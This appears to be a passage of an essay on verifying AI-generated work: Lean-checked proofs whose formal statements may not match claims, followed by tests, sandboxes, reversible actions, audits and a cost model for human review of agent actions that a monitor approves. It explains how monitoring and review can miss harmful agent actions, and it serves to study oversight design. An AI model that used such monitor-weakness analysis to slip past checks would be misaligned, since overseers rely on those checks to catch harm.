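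An AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) reported checks on all 175,187 of its modules and posted the files so that others could repeat the checks. Lean's kernel and three others accepted the proof, one of them in just over three minutes. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out, about another result, that people don't have to take a company's word for a proof that anyone can check by machine. A dental clinic cannot confirm a software company's error rate this way.

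### What a checked proof leaves open

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A Lean version stated for "natural numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

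People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Miltiadis Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misworded the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version replaced an exact equality with a subtraction that gives zero when the true answer is negative, so 3 + 3 counted as a match for 20. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 was the wrong sum for every one except 6. Adding more kernels can't fix this because they all check the same statement.

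The formal statement fairly often differs from the advertised one. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of these (13%), the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code might well assume so. The website Artificial Wasteland tested 26 of its own Lean files in *The Footprint Moved*. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

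Someone therefore has to read the statement, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a single short definition from Mathlib, a library that human experts have checked. Other statements are much longer. Xena describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups (a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry) whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly outside Mathlib. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully, and considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A proof is reasonable evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, but not against mistakes that would make it easier to prove.

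The written version of a proof can also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof published with it. The formal proof can be correct even if the written one is not, but a mathematician who studies the written proof could learn an argument that nobody has checked.

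A kernel could likewise confirm a proof that the dental company's script merges exactly the records that share a surname and phone number. Thousands of patients would still lose their records even though the proof was valid.

### What the Yang–Mills committee decided

In late October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The written proof ran to 1,147 pages (Julien Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). OpenAI gave the material to five outside experts.

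*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) is a series of public statements. On 3 November, the group reported that they did not need to recheck the logic, but were checking whether the definitions matched the standard ones and whether the formal proof matched the informal account. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

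At first, OpenAI's formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee's experts therefore decided what a proof would have to show, which required knowing what physicists mean by the theory. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the standard account of the problem (Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*).

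The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. A kernel can list the results a proof uses, but it can't determine whose ideas they were or how much credit those people deserve. Credit depends on the customs of a field, and its members may disagree about it.

The committee's third decision was when to publish. It had withheld the proof while checking it, and many people objected. Its members defended a short delay but conceded that the group applying such a policy should not set it. They released all the remaining material, marked it as unassessed, and called for an open discussion within the physics community. They had put their names to their decisions, explained them to critics and changed their policy, which is much of what Bovens means by accountability, though the only sanction they faced was damage to their reputations.

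The committee spent about a month on its first submission, and most theorems will never get a review from five experts. But according to Xena, a Lean expert can typically check a statement easily. At an hour per statement, one person could read the statements of all 290 theorems in about seven weeks, whereas reading the proofs might be impossible.

### Tests, sandboxes and reversible actions

Most pipelines have no formal statement to prove, so companies use weaker checks. A passing test shows only that the program gave the expected result on that input. If a tester draws n inputs at random from real use and the program handles them all correctly, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for audits. Two hundred passes can rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%. This bound holds only if the expected results come from a source that doesn't share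 the program's mistake, and only while real use stays the same.

A sandbox limits the damage that code can do. Xena describes taking this precaution with 13 million lines of AI-written Lean code from Anthropic, because running unfamiliar code could in theory delete files. The protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but it does require that the sandbox have no holes and contain nothing valuable. A sandbox also doesn't make the result correct. If the dental script had run in a sandbox on a copy of the database, it would have harmed nobody, but an engineer would still have had to notice the missing patients before using the copy.

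Making an action reversible guarantees that someone can undo it within a certain time. If people have a probability q of noticing a mistake on any given day, the probability that it is still unnoticed after d days is:

(1 − q)^d

If someone has a 20% chance of noticing a mistake each day, 21% of mistakes would still be unnoticed when a seven-day backup expired, but only about 0.1% when a 30-day one did. Some mistakes are never noticed. The coding agents that Cuadron and Gupta left to work alone eventually fixed only 14–33% of the hidden tests that failed, although they were free to change the code. Restoring a database also can't recall a leaked password or undo a treatment that a dentist gave without seeing an allergy warning.

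These guarantees are narrower than the kernel's, but a company can combine them. Testing the script on a copy and keeping the original records for 90 days would have protected the clinics better than another model's approval.

### When a person or institution has to decide

Every pipeline needs an answerable owner, meaning a person or organisation that must explain its failures and has the authority to change its checks. With such an owner, an automated check can be the last one when mistakes are minor or easy to undo and the people affected will notice them and can get them corrected. Their complaints then reveal many of the errors an audit would find. Even a checker that shares many of the generator's errors can then be used without serious harm.

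Regular audits are necessary when small losses add up or the people harmed are unlikely to complain. A job applicant whom a model wrongly ranks low, for example, may never find out. Audits work only if the auditor can establish the right answers for a sample of cases by a method that doesn't repeat the checker's mistakes. The less independent the checker is of the generator, the less its own reports can replace an audit.

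A person or institution should decide individual cases when one mistake could cause a loss that nobody can undo or adequately compensate for. But review helps only if the reviewer has the time and information to catch the mistake. If not, the company should make the action reversible, send fewer cases to review, or stop automating the action. Automation is easier to justify when the check is both independent and tied to ground truth, as a proof kernel is once experts have agreed on the statement to be proved.

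Disputes over values also need a human decision, because there is no correct answer to check against until someone with the right to decide has decided. A company can't use a better checker to find out whether the clinics would accept the risk of losing records. But people don't always have to decide each case separately. The clinics could agree once that nobody may permanently delete a record without their consent, and software could then enforce that rule thousands of times.

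| Decision | Possible loss | Can someone establish the right answer? | Can those harmed get a remedy? | Suitable endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a menu in an internal tool | Small and reversible | Yes, by looking at it | Yes, by telling the team | An answerable owner |
| Labelling products in an online shop | Small per item, but repeated | Yes, for a sample | Usually, through a refund | An owner and regular audits |
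| Ranking job applicants | A lost opportunity | Partly, since people disagree about merit | Rarely, unless they learn of the error | People set the criteria and decide contested cases, and auditors check the rest |
| Permanently deleting patient records | Possibly irreparable | Yes, by testing on a copy | Only partly, through money | The clinics decide each case, unless the company makes deletion reversible |

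The law may require more than this. The EU's rules on human oversight of hiring systems, for example, would apply whatever a company's own calculations showed.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents submit 10,000 actions for approval each day, of which 5 are harmful. The monitor misses 10% of the harmful ones, so one gets through every two days on average. The company could also pay people $60 an hour to spend two minutes reviewing each action, which would cost $20,000 a day. Suppose these reviewers catch 5% of the harmful actions the monitor misses, about the rate Anthropic's testers managed.

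daily saving = harmful actions × monitor's miss rate × reviewers' catch rate × loss per harmful action

The first three terms give 5 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the reviewers stop one harmful action every 40 days. If each would have cost $2,000, the review saves $50 a day. Even perfect reviewers would save only $1,000 a day, so no amount of training could make the review worth its cost. The company would do better with an answerable owner and occasional audits. Auditing 300 approvals a month, at ten minutes each, would cost $3,000. It would probably reveal a breakdown in which 1% of approvals were harmful, though it couldn't confirm an error rate as low as one in 20,000.

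If each harmful action costs $2 million, the same review saves $50,000 a day, or $30,000 more than it costs. The result reverses if any one of these assumptions changes enough:

| Assumption | Value in the example | Review costs more than it saves if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions submitted per day | 5 | below 2 |
| Monitor's miss rate | 10% | below 4% |
| Reviewers' catch rate | 5% | below 2% |
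| Loss per harmful action | $2 million | below $800,000 |
| Daily cost of review | $20,000 | above $50,000 |

The catch rate is the least certain of these. The results for Anthropic's testers were consistent with a true rate from 2% to 11%, and at 2% the review only breaks even. The calculation also ignores wrongful refusals. If reviewers refused 1% of legitimate actions, about 100 a day, and each refusal cost $300 in delays, the $30,000 advantage would disappear.

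Reviewers might also make the company less careful. If managers relaxed the monitor because people were checking everything, and its miss rate rose from 10% to 10.6%, slightly more of the harmful actions would get through than with the original monitor and no reviewers.

Even where review pays for itself, it may be a poor use of money. With reviewers, the company would still lose $950,000 a day on average. Halving the monitor's miss rate would save $500,000 a day without any reviewers, and backups that recovered 90% of each loss would save $900,000. If all the harmful actions were among 500 that the company could identify in advance as irreversible, reviewers could spend ten minutes on each for $5,000 a day. If that raised their catch rate to 39%, the rate in the study of hidden Python defects, they would save $390,000 a day. They might not reach that rate in a job where harmful actions are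 so rare.

The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. If customers would lose the $2 million but the company expected to pay them less than 40% of it, review would cost the company more than it saved, though it would still be worthwhile for the company and its customers together.
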